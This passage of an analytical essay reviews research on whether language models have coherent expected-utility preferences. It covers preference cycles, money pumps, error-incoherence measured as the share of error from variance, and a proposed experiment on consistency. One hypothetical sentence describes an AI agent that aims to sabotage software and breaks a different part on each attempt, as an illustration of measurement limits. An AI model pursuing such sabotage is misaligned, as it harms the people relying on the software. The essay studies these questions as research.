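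This is probably the best evidence from current models for the forecast that capable systems will behave as EU maximisers. The method is limited, though, because it relies on noise in choices to measure how far apart two utilities are. A strict maximiser that preferred $100 to $50 would choose it every time, so the formula could rank the two sums but couldn't measure how much more the maximiser valued the larger one. Testing for strict maximisation requires choices like those in the Allais paradox, where some combinations of answers fit no utility function. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates reasoning models on the four axioms themselves.

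Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predicted models' answers to open-ended questions. They asked, for example, which one painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. A strict maximiser would do so every time, unless several options were tied.

### What a forced choice hides

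Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. A model is decisive if it reliably picks the same outcome however they present the pair. Larger models were more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes also satisfies completeness, and an agent that can't rank them still has to reply with a letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness differently, as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model could score 100% by choosing among them at random.

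A better test would be to add £10 to one side of an evenly balanced choice, such as to the bicycle when the alternative is the holiday. A model that would choose £10 over nothing, but still chose the holiday half the time, would be behaving like an agent with incomplete preferences rather than an indifferent one.

When models were unsure, they often kept choosing the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict choices much better when they average results over both orders of the options, so that always choosing A counts as an even split.

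Averaging is a reasonable way to find a model's underlying ranking, but it also hides habits that a trader could exploit. Suppose a model picks whichever option is labelled A when two options are close in value. A trader could offer it a holiday as option A in exchange for its bicycle, then offer the bicycle back as option A in exchange for the holiday and £1. If the habit is strong enough to outweigh £1, the model loses £1 each round, even though its averaged preferences look consistent.

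Adding a neutral option can make a model's measured preferences disappear. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

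The neutral answer could mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, so it doesn't show that the model's preferences are incomplete. It might also be a stock answer learned in training that the model wouldn't follow if it had to allocate medicine. But the two scales give different results for the same preferences, and someone who knew only one result would badly mispredict the other. The original question is also unclear because it presents two pieces of news without specifying that one rules out the other. A model that prefers to hear about a rescue in Japan hasn't necessarily agreed to let ten Americans die.

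The two groups also disagree about how much wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed the questions inside long records of software work. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

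Both findings could be right. When outcomes range from a gift of $10 to a global catastrophe, utilities can stay highly correlated even if many choices between similarly valued outcomes change. A money pump would probably use those choices, so the high correlations are little evidence that a trader couldn't find a money pump.

### Noise or real inconsistency

A model whose choices are a little random will sometimes produce a cycle even if its underlying ranking is transitive. To allow for this, researchers often test a weaker condition: if a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it must choose X over Z at least half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to seven moral principles, checking whether any single ranking agrees with a model's choices at least half the time on every pair.

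*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama models' choices between gambles against this condition and another that allows a model to draw on several transitive rankings. Each model faced five sets of gambles in six question formats. Most of the models were close to transitive on this test, with only 11 violations in total. One small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, produced seven of them and was the only model to violate both conditions at once.

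In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found much more inconsistency using a stricter condition. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Under their condition, if a model chooses X over Y 63% of the time and Y over Z 92% of the time, it must choose X over Z at least 92% of the time. The models violated this by more than chance could explain in nearly every case, and still did so when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

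Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain such results. But their condition assumes that every option has the same amount of noise, whereas the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the amount vary. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If the utility of X has a standard deviation of 3, and the other two have 0.5, the formula gives these frequencies:

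| Choice | Difference in average utility | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 63% |
| Y over Z | 1 | 92% |
| X over Z | 2 | 74% |

A single ranking produced these choices, yet they fail the stricter condition, so violating that condition doesn't by itself refute the formula. The car example is stronger evidence against it, because unequal noise can't turn a single ranking into a cycle in which the model makes each choice more than half the time.

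Chawla and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model contains several transitive rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Such a model would resemble the board of Alice, Bob and Carol. Fitting several rankings often predicted new choices better than fitting one.

This can't be the whole explanation. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city was larger took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Cities have only one true order of size, so some of those rankings must contain factual mistakes. The method found only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, which leaves the inconsistency there unexplained.

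The number of rankings needed also doesn't change steadily with model size. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B needed about two rankings, and the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B needed one. On jokes, Gemma 3 12B needed one and Gemma 4 31B needed about three. These results and those of Mazeika and colleagues fit Bales's weaker claim that optimisation brings systems closer to maximising expected utility without making them strict maximisers.

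### How results vary between attempts

The research on repeatability began with an informal survey in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's perceptions and, as with Stanovich's comparison of humans with animals, respondents may have mistaken varied behaviour for incoherence.

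Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgments with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors. They split a model's error on each task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

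A model's error-incoherence, the share of its total error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model gets better for users. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. An older model answers 14 half the time and 18 the other half. Its average answer is 16, so its squared bias is 36, its variance is 4 and its total error is 40. A newer model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average answer is 11, so its squared bias and variance are both 1 and its total error is 2. The newer model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 10% for the older model.

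Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and older than today's leading models. They used difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repair tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. In most tests they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software, they compared each repair's results on a list of checks with a perfect result, in which it passed them all.

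Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, attempts in which a model took more actions showed the same pattern.

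Longer reasoning may be a symptom of this variation, though, rather than its cause. A model may reason for longer when it has started badly or revised an earlier conclusion. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If more reasoning always made results less repeatable, error-incoherence should have risen.

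Among the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though those results were noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at identifying the minimum than at reaching it reliably.

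The paper predicts that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. It argues that very few of the ways a system could behave amount to optimising one fixed goal, so training a system to do so will be hard. But very few possible strings of letters are grammatical English, and training has produced models that write it fluently. The argument shows only that optimisation won't arise by chance, and few people expected that it would.

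Variance is also an imperfect sign that a system lacks a goal. An AI agent with the goal of sabotaging a piece of software could break a different part on each attempt, and its error-incoherence would be high even though its goal stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using tasks with clear right answers. They accept that if developers trained a system towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as it became more capable.

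### Averaging several attempts

A system can reduce the variation by attempting a task several times and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 attempts at each question. Averaging left the bias unchanged and reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. If the newer model in the example above did the same, it would get these results:

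| Attempts averaged | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Reduction in error per added attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 11% | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 1.031 | 3% | 0.004 |

This roughly measures how much computing repeatability takes, since 32 attempts take about 32 times as much as one. The computing required rises steeply as the system nears full consistency, as it did in the toy model of consistency. Averaging is also impossible for many real-world actions. A system that has sent an email or sold a house can't try again and average the results.

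Greater repeatability can make a system's preferences less consistent. Suppose a model draws on the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol equally often. If it answers each of the three comparisons once, it has a two in three chance of preferring X to Y, and the same chance of preferring Y to Z and Z to X. Its chance of producing a cycle is one in three. If it instead takes the majority of 101 attempts at each comparison, it gives the same answers almost every time, but its chance of producing a cycle rises to over 99%.

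### What the results leave out

None of these results shows the benefits or drawbacks of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with better scores on a general knowledge test were more consistent, but those models were also mostly larger and trained on more data. A model might become more consistent simply because it understands the questions better. That would support the forecast, since consistency would develop without extra work as understanding improved, but it wouldn't show that consistency improves performance or that developers would pay extra for more of it.

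One experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes closer to measuring a cost. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so changing a model's stated preferences seems fairly easy. But the share of free-form answers in which it chose its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Developers may find it easier to make a model's questionnaire answers consistent than to make its behaviour match them.

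Goal-directedness can be measured from behaviour, but the measures are hard to apply to large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, asked how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if it were pursuing a randomly chosen reward than if it were acting at random. A system with a 90% probability of pursuing a reward scores 0.9/0.1 = 9. They trained a program to estimate this score from 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The same approach would not work for a real business, which has too many states.

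### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

A better experiment would vary consistency and keep everything else the same. Researchers could give several copies of one model the same amount of training, then have each run a simulated wholesale business. One copy would spend all its training learning the business. The others would spend 5%, 20% or 50% of theirs learning to avoid preference cycles and Allais-type reversals, whatever the order or wording of the options. The researchers would need to fix the list of outcomes beforehand, so that nobody could explain away a loss as a payment for the pleasure of trading.

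They would then run each copy in markets with no adversary, with an adversary that could only offer honest trades, and with one that could also lie. The first would measure waste, and the second would measure losses to money pumps, which the adversary should be able to search for beforehand on a duplicate of the system. If the more consistent copies lost less to the honest adversary but just as much to the one that could lie, that would support Bales's point that immunity to money pumps is worth little when adversaries have other methods.

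The researchers have to measure success by profit, because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. A model that always preferred whichever product came first in the alphabet would have transitive preferences but soon go bankrupt. The researchers should also subtract each copy's computing costs from its profit, and include a copy that isn't trained to be consistent but follows Thornley's policy on options it has turned down. If that copy did as well as the others, developers could get the same protection more cheaply.

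The researchers could separate bad preferences from bad forecasts by using the method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its probabilities and its choice, then find the preferences that best explain the choice given those probabilities. A copy that bought too many umbrellas because it overestimated the chance of rain would then count as a poor forecaster, but its preferences could still be consistent.

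The experiment would need many attempts. If a model accepts a losing trade 1% of the time, 30 attempts have only a 26% chance of revealing this, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. An adversary that could make millions of offers would easily get the model to accept a losing trade.

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Share of training spent on consistency | Profit with no adversary | Loss to an honest adversary | Net profit |
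|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100,000 | £5,000 | £95,000 |
| 5% | £101,000 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| 20% | £97,000 | £200 | £96,800 |
| 50% | £85,000 | £0 | £85,000 |

Here a little training in consistency raises net profit even without an adversary, but further training lowers it. Bales would expect something like this, whereas a defender of the forecast would expect net profit to keep rising until the system was fully consistent. The researchers would also have to count the cycles left in the most profitable copy, since 5% of the training might already have removed them all. They could then repeat the experiment with larger models to test whether the most profitable level of consistency rises with capability.
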